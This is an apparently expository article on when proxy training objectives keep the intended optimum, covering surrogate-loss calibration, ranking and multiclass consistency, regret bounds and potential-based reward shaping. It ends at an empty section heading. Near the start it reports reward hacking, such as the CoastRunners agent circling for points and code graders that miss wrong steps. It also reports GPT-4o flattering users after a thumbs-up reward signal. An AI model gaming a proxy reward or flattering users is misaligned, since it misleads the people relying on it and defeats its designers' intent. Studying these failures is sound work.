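# When proxy training objectives preserve the intended optimal behaviour, and when they do not

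## Proxy objectives and the ways they can agree with a target

In machine learning, a proxy objective is a quantity that a training procedure optimises in place of the target objective, the quantity the designer cares about. Designers usually use a proxy because the target is impractical to train on. Some targets are too hard to compute with, some reward a system too rarely for it to learn, and nobody has managed to write down many others, such as "a helpful answer". Training on a proxy works often enough to be standard practice, but it sometimes goes badly wrong. Theorists study when the behaviour that scores best on the proxy also scores best on the target and, when it does not, how large the loss can be.

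### Three proxies

The target for a spam filter, for example, is its error rate, and the matching measure is the 0–1 loss, which is one for each misfiled message and zero for the rest. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that finding the filter with the fewest errors on a sample is computationally intractable for many families of filters. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which is a tractable function of the margin. The margin is the size of the filter's score for a message, made positive if the score points to the right label and negative if it points to the wrong one. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, which is e raised to minus the margin.

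The surrogate and the error count can rank two filters differently. Suppose one filter, tried on ten messages, makes a single confident mistake (margin −3) and gets the other nine right with margin 3. Its exponential losses add up to about 20.5. A second filter gets three messages narrowly wrong (margin −0.1) and seven right with margin 1, for a total of about 5.9. The second filter has the lower loss but three times as many errors. If the surrogate is well chosen ("calibrated") and the model can represent any function, a filter that minimises the surrogate also minimises the error count.

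OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The researchers wanted an agent to finish the boat race in the game CoastRunners quickly, but they trained it on the points the game awards for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a shaping reward (an extra reward for progress along the way) that changed the optimal policy. More training would not have helped, since circling the lagoon earned more points than the agent could get by completing the course.

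The third case comes from language models. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Proxies with more clear-cut criteria also have gaps. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that unit tests for generated code are inherently incomplete, and that automatic graders of mathematics usually do not verify the intermediate steps.

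### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and a policy's score is its expected return. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible score, and a task may have several.

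A chat model is a simpler case of the same setup. The prompt is the state, a complete response is the action, and the run ends after one step, so the policy's score on a prompt is the average reward of its responses.

Much of the theory depends on expected return being linear in a policy's visit counts. The visit count for a state and action is the discounted number of times the policy can be expected to take that action in that state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write expected return as the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking the action in that state times its visit count. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of a run to decide which of two policies to follow, its expected return is the average of theirs.

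Regret is the target value that a designer loses by using the chosen policy or classifier instead of the best one available. The available ones make up the hypothesis class, the set of predictors or policies that a given model can represent. No real model can represent every rule. A linear classifier, for instance, can separate spam from other mail only by a flat boundary.

The last term is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π, where π(y) is the probability that π gives response y. If a model starts out giving each of three answers a third of the time and ends up always giving the same one, its divergence from its starting point is log 3, or about 1.1. The divergence is infinite if π ever gives a response that π₀ never gives.

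### Three answers to one question

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. Answer A is correct and complete, B is correct but incomplete, and C is wrong. Their target rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.

Suppose a proxy scores answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.5. Its highest score goes to A, as the target's does, so a model that can produce all three answers and is trained to the optimum will always give A. A smaller model that cannot produce A will learn to give C, because the proxy scores C above B. But C is the wrong answer and scores 0 under the target, while B scores 0.8.

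A proxy with scores 1, 0.1 and 0 repairs that fault, since it puts the three answers in the right order. If any one is removed, the better of the remaining two still has the higher score. But language models sample their answers, so a policy is generally a mixture of answers, and this proxy can misrank mixtures. For example, a model might choose between playing safe with B and committing to a guess that turns out to be A half the time and C the other half. The guess has an expected proxy score of 0.5, against 0.1 for B, but an expected target value of 0.5, against 0.8 for B. Because the proxy's scores are spaced differently from the target values, it misranks B against every mixture of A and C in which A has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8.

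A proxy ranks every mixture correctly only if its scores are the target rewards multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. On the target, B is worth as much as a mixture of 80 per cent A and 20 per cent C. The proxy must also give B the same score as that mixture, so B's score must be four-fifths of the way up from C's score to A's. If C's proxy score is c and A's is c + k, where k is positive because A has to beat C, then B's is c + 0.8k. These scores are the target rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C, multiplied by k, plus c. For example, the scores 5, 4.6 and 3 qualify, with k = 2 and c = 3.

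The same result holds for any number of answers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established it in the 1940s for choices between lotteries, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends it to returns in a Markov decision process. In tasks with many steps, the returns must still match up to scale and a constant, but the rewards for single steps can differ in more ways. This makes safe forms of shaping possible, as *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed.

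### Four grades of agreement

The example separates several senses in which a proxy can agree with a target. The weakest is *same optimum*, which means that whatever is best under the proxy is also best under the target. *Same order of single options* means that the proxy ranks individual answers (or, in a longer task, policies that never randomise) as the target does. *Same order of all policies* extends this to policies that randomise. Each sense implies the one before it, so long as the model can represent every policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that reward functions that order all policies alike have the same optimal policies, but that reward functions with the same optimal policies do not always order all policies alike.

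If a proxy and its target rank all policies in the same order, they also rank any restricted set of policies in the same order, because removing policies does not reorder the rest. When they are only known to agree on the optimal policy, they may disagree about which remaining policy is best once a restriction excludes that optimum.

The fourth grade, *bounded regret*, allows the proxy and target to favour different policies but limits how much target reward is lost by optimising the proxy. Suppose that the proxy score of every answer is within ε of its target reward. Then the policy that scores best under the proxy falls short of the best available policy by at most 2ε, because the proxy can underrate the better policy by at most ε and overrate the worse one by at most ε. The argument also holds for any restricted set. For example, scores of 0.85, 0.95 and 0 are within 0.15 of the target,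 so the regret cannot exceed 0.3. With all three answers available, a model trained on this proxy gives B, for a regret of 0.2.

| Proxy scores for A, B, C | Same optimum | Same order of single options | Same order of all policies | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.5 | yes | no | no | 0.90 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | yes | yes | no | 0.70 |
| 5, 4.6, 3 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 0.85, 0.95, 0 | no | no | no | 0.28 |

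The last column gives the largest gap in target value between two policies, mixtures included, when the proxy scores the worse policy at least as high as the better one. Skalse and Abate use this quantity, divided by the gap between the best and worst achievable target values (here 1), to judge measures of distance between reward functions. The proxy in the bottom row fails every exact test, including the one for the optimum, but its largest gap is much smaller than those of the top two proxies. It may well be the better choice for a designer who doubts that training will reach the optimum or that the model can represent it.

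However, the error ε is only a crude guide. The scores 5, 4.6 and 3 are each at least 3 away from the target, yet optimising them loses nothing on the target. A target of 0.01, 0.008 and 0 and a proxy of −0.01, −0.008 and 0 differ by at most 0.02, but the proxy reverses the target's ranking. Skalse and Abate make both points about raw distance in general. A useful measure has to discount differences in scale and added constants first.

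Researchers usually judge learned reward models by ranking accuracy, which Shang and colleagues define as the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response above the alternatives. The proxy with scores 1, 0.1 and 0 would have perfect accuracy, but this establishes only the order of single options, and only for the responses in the test set.

### Five positions

Researchers have defended several positions on what a designer should ask of a proxy. Work on surrogate losses in classification aims to match the target's optimum, on the ground that a flexible enough model with enough data will get close to it. The literature on reward shaping describes ways to change a reward while preserving its ranking of all policies. More recent work measures the distance between reward functions and uses it to bound regret. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a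 model of human preferences supplies the reward, the usual remedy is to keep the trained policy near a reference policy, typically with a penalty on KL divergence, so that the proxy has to be right only about behaviour close to the reference policy's.

The fifth position is that no imperfect proxy is safe to optimise without further restrictions. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is available, raising the proxy return can lower the true return unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

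These positions differ on three points. The first is limited capacity. Bartlett and colleagues' central bound assumes that the classifier may be any measurable function, whereas Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, holds that consistency in that unrestricted sense "is not relevant" to learning with a smaller hypothesis class. The second is change in the data or the environment after training, since two rewards that agree under one set of transition probabilities may disagree under another. The third is training that stops short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues, writing on invariance, suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies because practical algorithms are often not guaranteed to find the best one.

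Much of the apparent disagreement about proxies comes from people asking different questions. A statistician who recommends a surrogate loss wants to know where training ends up given enough model capacity and data. A critic of proxies wants to know whether any change that improves the proxy score could make the result worse on the target. The proxy that scores the three answers 1, 0 and 0.5 passes the statistician's test but fails the critic's, so the two can judge it differently without either being wrong.

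## The case for matching the optimum: surrogate losses in classification

Statisticians trust surrogate losses because of a theorem about classification with two labels. Bartlett and colleagues showed exactly which surrogates have the same optimum as the error rate, and how much avoidable error can remain when training approaches but doesn't reach the surrogate's minimum.

### Why training replaces the error count

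A spam filter's error count is a step function of its scores. A small change to the filter's parameters usually leaves every message on the same side of the boundary, so the count doesn't change and gives a training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the parameters. A convex surrogate, whose graph never bends downwards, has a nonzero slope wherever the loss can still be reduced. If the scores are also linear in the parameters, the average surrogate loss is convex in the parameters, and an algorithm that follows the slope downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural networks lack this guarantee because their scores are not linear in their weights, but training them still requires a slope.

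If m is the margin, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), the logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the exponential loss is e⁻ᵐ. Bartlett and colleagues also study the truncated quadratic loss, which is the square of the hinge loss. All four are convex and penalize correct answers with a small margin as well as wrong answers.

There is also a statistical reason to use surrogate losses. Some families of classifiers are so rich that the error count on a sample does not indicate the error rate on new messages. Bartlett and colleagues point out that, for some of these families, the average surrogate loss on the same sample still gives an upper bound on the error rate.

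### The risk at a single input

Take all the messages that look the same to the filter, and suppose that 70 per cent of them are spam. The best the filter can do is to call them all spam and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Now let the filter give these messages a score s, where a positive score means spam. If φ is the surrogate loss and p is the probability of spam, the expected surrogate loss on these messages is

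C(s) = p φ(s) + (1 − p) φ(−s).

A model with unlimited capacity can set the score for each kind of message separately, so it minimises the surrogate loss over all mail by minimising the conditional risk, C, for each kind.

For the exponential loss with p = 0.7, the conditional risk is 0.7e⁻ˢ + 0.3eˢ. It is lowest at s = ½ log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42, where it equals 0.917. Among zero or negative scores, which fail to label the messages spam, the lowest risk is 1, at s = 0. Any score that fails to label them spam therefore has a risk at least 0.083 above the minimum.

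Bartlett and colleagues base their definition on this gap. Let H(p) be the lowest conditional risk that any score can reach, and H⁻(p) the lowest that a score can reach if it is zero or has the wrong sign. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if H⁻(p) is greater than H(p) for every p other than ½. Predicting the less likely label then always carries a strictly higher conditional risk than the minimum, even when the two labels are almost equally likely.

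A convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. This condition is enough because of the slope of C at s = 0, which is (2p − 1) times the slope of φ at zero. When spam is the more likely label, 2p − 1 is positive, so the slope of C is negative and a small positive score lowers the risk. Because C is convex, no negative score can lower the risk below its value at s = 0.

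The hinge loss passes this test because its kink is at a margin of one. A convex loss with a kink at zero fails it. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones, which is strictly convex and always decreasing. At p = 0.6, its conditional risk rises in both directions from s = 0, and the same happens for every p between ⅓ and ⅔. Training to the optimum would therefore give every message in that range a score of zero, whichever label was more likely. A loss can also be calibrated without being convex, as the S-shaped sigmoid loss is.

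### From the surrogate to the error rate

Calibration concerns the exact minimum. The main theorem covers predictors that only come near it. Write R(f) for the error rate of a classifier f and R* for the lowest error rate that any classifier could have, and write Rφ(f) and Rφ* for the corresponding surrogate risks. Then for every classifier and every distribution of data,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*.

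The function ψ depends only on the loss. For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(t) = φ(0) − H((1 + t)/2), where t is the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. This is the least extra surrogate loss that a wrong sign can incur at an input with that difference. When p = 0.7, t is 0.4, and for the exponential loss ψ(0.4) is the 0.083 found above.

The proof has three steps:

1. At an input where f has the right sign, it makes no avoidable errors. Where it has the wrong sign, its excess error is |2p − 1|, the difference between the two label probabilities. The average of these amounts over all inputs is R(f) − R*.
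2. Wherever the sign is wrong, the excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(|2p − 1|), by the definition of ψ. Wherever the sign is right, it is at least zero, which is also ψ(0). Hence the excess surrogate risk is at least the average, over inputs, of ψ applied to the excess error at each.
3. Since ψ is convex, the average of its values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The average excess error is R(f) − R*, and the theorem follows.

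If the loss is not convex, the gap H⁻ − H may not be convex in t. In that case, Bartlett and colleagues take ψ to be the largest convex function that never exceeds the gap.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better bound of this form exists, because at every level of excess error some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to equality. For example, suppose every message has a spam probability of 0.6 and the filter gives each a score just below zero. Its error rate is 0.6, which is 0.2 above the minimum, but its exponential risk is only about 0.02 above the minimum. They also prove that calibration is necessary, since for any uncalibrated loss there is a distribution on which the surrogate risk can approach its minimum while the error rate does not approach its own.

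The following table shows the results of their formulas for four losses. The middle columns give the best score and the conditional risks at p = 0.7, and the last column gives the largest excess error compatible with an excess surrogate risk of 0.02.

| Loss | Best score | Lowest risk | Lowest risk without the right sign | ψ(t) | Cap on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | t | 0.02 |
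| Truncated quadratic | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1 | t² | 0.14 |
| Exponential | 0.42 | 0.917 | 1 | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 0.20 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.693 | about t²/2 for small t | 0.20 |

The hinge loss looks far better on this measure, and its relative advantage grows as training improves. If the excess surrogate risk falls a hundredfold, to 0.0002, the cap for the hinge loss also falls a hundredfold, but the cap for the exponential and logistic losses falls only tenfold, to 0.02.

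The gap narrows partly because a given excess surrogate risk is easier to reach with some losses than with others. In the bounds that Bartlett and colleagues derive for learning from n examples, the part of the excess due to the finite sample can shrink as fast as 1/n for strongly curved losses, while the best rate for flatter ones approaches 1/√n. In the worst case, converting a curved loss's excess risk to errors takes the square root, which turns 1/n into 1/√n, so the faster rate roughly offsets the weaker conversion.

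The caps in the table are also worst cases, which arise when the labels are almost evenly split at many inputs. If one label has a probability of at least 0.7 everywhere, each wrong sign adds at least 0.083 of exponential loss for every 0.4 of excess error. An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 therefore caps excess error at about 0.096 instead of 0.20, and 0.0002 caps it at about 0.001 instead of 0.02. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version for distributions in which near-even labels are rare, and under the most favourable of these conditions their bound favours the curved losses.

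### Smooth losses and the square root

The exponential, logistic and truncated quadratic losses all have a ψ that behaves like t² near zero, so the excess error can be as large as the square root of the excess surrogate risk, up to a constant. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that this square-root rate is exact for every convex margin loss that is twice continuously differentiable and has the required slope and some curvature at zero. The paper states the result for H-consistency bounds, which compare a predictor with the best in a limited class and include the excess risk bound as a special case.

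The reason is visible at a single input where the probabilities of the two labels differ by a small amount t. The slope of the conditional risk at zero is proportional to t. If the loss is curved at zero, the risk stops falling after a distance that is also proportional to t, so the total drop, roughly slope times distance, is proportional to t². A hinge has no curvature at zero, so the risk keeps falling until the margin reaches one, however small t is, and the drop is proportional to t. Mao and colleagues extend the square-root rate to classification with many labels, including for the cross-entropy loss usually used to train neural network classifiers.

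Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) show in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* that a convex loss can be both smooth and efficient at converting surrogate improvement into fewer errors. Many researchers had taken the preceding result to mean that it could not be both. For any target loss with finitely many possible predictions, they construct a convex surrogate with a continuous gradient, such that the excess target risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. They start from a standard function, such as the one that generates the cross-entropy loss, and add a term that encodes the structure of the target loss.

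The two results are compatible. With two labels, the cross-entropy version of the new loss is a logistic curve cut at the middle, with a straight segment inserted for margins between −1 and 1. This loss is smooth enough for efficient optimisation, but it lacks the curvature at zero that the square-root theorem requires. The constant factor here is two, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 means an excess error of at most 0.04. For K labels the factor is K, and for richer outputs it depends on the structure of the target loss. The square-root rate is therefore a property of the smooth losses in common use, and a designer who needs a linear rate can choose a loss that provides it.

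### More than two labels

With three or more labels, a model scores each label and predicts the one with the highest score. A two-label loss can be extended to this case in several natural ways. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, found that some of these extensions no longer guarantee that minimising the loss also minimises the error rate, even when the model has unlimited capacity.

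One popular version of the hinge loss, due to Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer, requires the correct label's score to exceed the highest other score by at least one and penalizes any shortfall. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at some input. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1 whichever label is correct. Raising the first label's score by d, where 0 < d ≤ 1, lowers the loss to 1 − d when that label is correct and raises it to 1 + d otherwise. The expected loss rises to 0.4(1 − d) + 0.6(1 + d), or 1 + 0.2d. The expected loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the optimal scores don't show which label is most likely.

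This failure occurs whenever every label has a probability below one half. If the first label had a probability of 0.6, the same calculation would give 1 − 0.2d, and training would correctly raise its score. Tewari and Bartlett show that replacing the hinge with any differentiable convex loss leaves the method inconsistent, because the comparison with the strongest rival causes the failure.

Other constructions fail for other reasons. Jason Weston and Chris Watkins add up a hinge for each rival label instead of using only the largest. With label probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the expected loss is lowest when the first two labels have equal scores and the third label's score is one lower. Smoothing this loss by squaring the hinge does restore consistency. Yoonkyung Lee, Yi Lin and Grace Wahba instead penalise high scores for the wrong labels and require the scores to sum to zero. Their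 construction is consistent with the ordinary hinge, but not with some other convex losses that pass the two-label test.

So calibration for two labels does not guarantee calibration for more, and each multiclass loss needs its own proof. According to Mao and colleagues, Tong Zhang proved consistency for cross-entropy in 2004. The failures refute the idea that any sensible-looking convex loss has the right optimum, but they do not count against the cross-entropy training that most classifiers now use.

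### Ranking

Ranking is harder still. A search engine has to order its results, and the natural target is an order that contradicts as few of its users' pairwise preferences as possible. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, prove that finding the best order is NP-hard in general, even given the exact frequency of each preference. So unless P = NP, no surrogate that can be minimised in polynomial time will always lead to the best order.

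Surrogates might still work when preferences are reasonably coherent. Duchi and colleagues test this under a strict condition. If users on balance prefer page 1 to page 2 and page 2 to page 3, they must prefer page 1 to page 3 by a margin at least as large as the other two margins combined. The standard convex surrogates add up, over all observed preferences, a convex penalty on the difference between the two pages' scores, and they fail even under this condition.

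Suppose, using proportions from one of their proofs, that 25 per cent of the preferences users express favour page 1 over page 2, 50 per cent favour page 1 over page 3, 24 per cent favour page 3 over page 1, and 1 per cent favour page 2 over page 3. The best order is 1, 2, 3, which contradicts only the 24 per cent. Minimising the exponential surrogate instead gives the pages scores of about 0.43, −1.40 and 0, which rank them 1, 3, 2. The preferences for page 3 over page 1 keep those two scores close together, while no preferences favour page 2 over page 1. Lowering page 2's score is therefore the easiest way to reduce the loss on the preferences for page 1 over page 2, and the 1 per cent that favour page 2 over page 3 are too few to keep it above page 3.

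The harm in this case is small, since the wrong order contradicts 25 per cent of preferences instead of 24. The theorem proves that the optimum is wrong but does not measure the resulting harm. It does apply to every convex penalty of this form that meets a mild growth condition, and adding margins that depend on the strength of each preference does not correct the optimum.

Duchi and colleagues offer a replacement surrogate that is linear in the score differences, with a separate penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit. Minimising it ranks pages by their net support, meaning the preferences in their favour minus those against. In the example the net support is 0.51 for page 1, −0.24 for page 2 and −0.27 for page 3, which gives the right order. The method is consistent only when net support agrees with the majority on every pair, so it too depends on the data. It did better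 than conventional ranking losses in their experiment on collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's tastes from those of others. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan later attributed the failures largely to unrealistic assumptions about the available data, and proposed a method that aggregates preferences.

### Inconsistent surrogates that are still useful

An inconsistent surrogate may still be the better choice in practice. Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, note that the Crammer–Singer loss often works well despite its wrong optimum. They study structured prediction, where each output has many parts, such as a tag for every word in a sentence. The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the sentence.

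Their main tool is the calibration function, which serves as ψ for general tasks. It gives the smallest excess surrogate risk at which a given amount of excess target loss can occur. If it is positive for every amount above some level, but not below it, the surrogate is consistent up to that level. Fully minimising the surrogate risk then guarantees a target loss within that level of the best possible. This is the bounded-regret grade of agreement, and ordinary consistency is the case where the level is zero.

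Consistency can be of little practical use if the calibration function is tiny. Struminsky and colleagues cite a bound by Osokin and others on the calibration function of a quadratic surrogate, which is consistent when the model can produce all the scores the target loss requires. For the 0–1 loss over k possible outputs, the bound is ε²/(4k), where ε is the excess target loss. Tagging each of 20 words with one of two tags gives about a million possible outputs. To guarantee an excess error rate below 0.1, training would have to bring the surrogate within about two billionths of its minimum, from a starting value of about one half. The number of training steps in their guarantee grows with the inverse square of the calibration function, so no practical amount of training would be enough.

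The earlier work also gives an example where a surrogate consistent only up to a positive level has an exponentially larger calibration function than a fully consistent one. Struminsky and colleagues extend the analysis with a lower bound that remains informative for inconsistent surrogates. They apply it to classification with a hierarchy of labels, where confusing closely related labels is penalised less than confusing distant ones. They find that there can be a trade-off between the best accuracy a surrogate can reach and how fast training approaches it, so a designer with a fixed amount of compute may reasonably give up the exact optimum.

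This concession applies to very large output spaces and does not affect the two-label theory. With two labels, the strongest claim for matching the optimum is that, if the loss is calibrated, then as the surrogate risk of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, their error rate approaches the lowest possible for any data distribution. The designer can check whether a loss is calibrated from its slope at a single point, without knowing the distribution.

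The claim rests on two assumptions, which Bartlett and colleagues state. The first is unlimited capacity, meaning that the classifier can be any rule. The inequality also holds for a linear filter, but it compares the filter's surrogate risk with the minimum over all functions. If the best linear filter has an exponential risk 0.3 above that minimum, the theorem caps its excess error at 0.71, which is too loose to be useful. Cao and colleagues argue that unlimited capacity is a reasonable assumption because modern networks have enough parameters.

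The second assumption is that training brings the surrogate risk close to its minimum. Bartlett and colleagues do not analyse the algorithms that would do this. Because of the square-root rate, the surrogate risk must be very close to its minimum to guarantee a small excess error. With the exponential loss, guaranteeing an excess error of at most 1 per cent requires a surrogate risk within 0.00005 of the minimum.

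## The case for matching the order of all policies: reward shaping

A calibrated surrogate loss has the same optimum as the error rate, but it can still rank other classifiers wrongly. Reinforcement learning offers a stronger guarantee. A designer can add rewards that guide learning without changing how any policies rank, as long as those rewards have a particular form. Researchers found that form by working out why simpler bonuses fail.

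### Bonuses for going in circles

Designers often add shaping rewards for progress, because an agent that earns a reward only at the goal may wander for a very long time before first reaching it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned rewards on the way towards the goal and lost none on the way back. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives a similar example of a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball, and so "vibrates" against it without ever trying to score.

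A three-state task is enough to reproduce the problem. An agent starts in state A and can move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal G, where it gets a reward of 1 and the run ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to G is worth 0.9 and looping between A and B forever is worth 0. If we add a bonus of 0.5 for each move from A to B, going straight to G is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Looping forever earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + …, or 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the best policy is now to loop and never reach G.

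### The shaping theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the general remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. Each move from s to s′ then earns, on top of its normal reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. By the theorem, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original for any choice of Φ, and no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

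To see why potential-based shaping is safe, take a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later potential except the last. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer can make this term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, shaping changes the run's return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the expected return of every policy shifts by the same constant.

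In the example, let B have a potential of 0.5, and A and G a potential of 0. The reward is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for moving from A to B, −0.5 for moving back, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for moving from B to G. Looping is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 per lap, and going straight to G is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. Both values are the same as without shaping because the starting state has a potential of 0.

The theorem covers only optimal policies, but the argument applies to every policy, including those that randomise. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the order of all policies. It also preserves the gaps between their returns, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return also falls short of the best original return by 0.05.

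### Why other bonuses can fail

The converse has a short proof for tasks with an end state. Suppose a designer has chosen an added reward F(s, s′) without knowing which moves the environment allows or what rewards they give. The environment might let the agent go from s₁ straight to the end state e, or reach it through s₂. The direct route adds F(s₁, e) to the return, and the detour adds F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e). If the detour adds more, by an amount d, suppose the direct route's original return is higher by d/2. The direct route is then better, but the agent prefers the detour. If the direct route adds more, the same construction works in reverse.

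The added reward is therefore safe in every environment only if the two amounts are equal for every pair of states, which means that

F(s₁, s₂) = F(s₁, e) − γF(s₂, e).

If we define Φ(s) as −F(s, e), the right-hand side becomes γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which is the potential-based form. An added reward that also depends on the action fails in a similar way. If two actions lead to the same state but earn different bonuses, the action with the smaller bonus may be slightly better under the original reward, and the bonuses can then reverse that ranking.

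The bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B fails this test even without a loop. Suppose the agent could also go directly from A to G for a reward of 1.1. This beats the route through B, which is worth 0.9, but the bonus raises that route to 1.4. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that language models write for reinforcement learning agents. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the loop but can still change which run is best. Bonuses at every step are worse, since they can reward the agent for taking longer to finish.

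Other bonuses can still be harmless. The original paper says only that other changes may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. In the three-state example, going straight to G remains the best policy for any bonus below about 0.21.

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still change the order of the others. If the agent can also take an exit from A worth 0.1, and the bonus is 0.2, then going to G is worth 1.1, looping 1.05 and the exit 0.1, so going to G is still the best policy. But if the agent could not learn the move from B to G, it would loop and earn no true reward. With potential-based shaping, it would take the exit instead. In their paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

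### Conditions that designers overlook

The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the task. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) each time the agent enters s′. With a potential of 5 at B and a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 0.5 for each move from A to B, the same as the original faulty bonus. Looping is then again worth more than finishing (2.63 versus 1.4).

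Final states need a potential of zero. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), this includes the state in which a training run is cut off after a fixed number of steps. Suppose B has a potential of 2 and the run stops after three moves. An agent that goes from A to B, back to A and to B again keeps a leftover of 0.9³ × 2 = 1.46, which is more than the 0.9 for reaching the goal. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes the leftover. If the system learns its potential from data, the designer has to impose this zero because the learning process doesn't ensure it.

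In tasks that never end, the potentials must be bounded. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the potential doubled at each step, the remaining term would grow as 1.8ⁿ instead of shrinking, and an agent could keep gaining shaping reward by moving to states with ever higher potential.

The potential can also be made to depend on actions as well as states. The total shaping reward from a state is then −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action a taken there, so shaping can change which action has the highest return. Many algorithms choose actions by their Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. To recover the right policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's Q-value before comparing actions.

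The potential may also change during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if each move earns γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where Φₜ is the potential at step t. A state's potential must have the same value when the agent arrives as when it next leaves. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that training on stored experience can break this pairing. If the system updates the arrival term of an old move but not its departure term, the terms no longer cancel. If it recomputes both with the current potential, the shaping is valid at that moment. But the rewards then change each time the potential is updated, and the theorem does not establish how well the agent will learn.

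### A dispute over arbitrary advice

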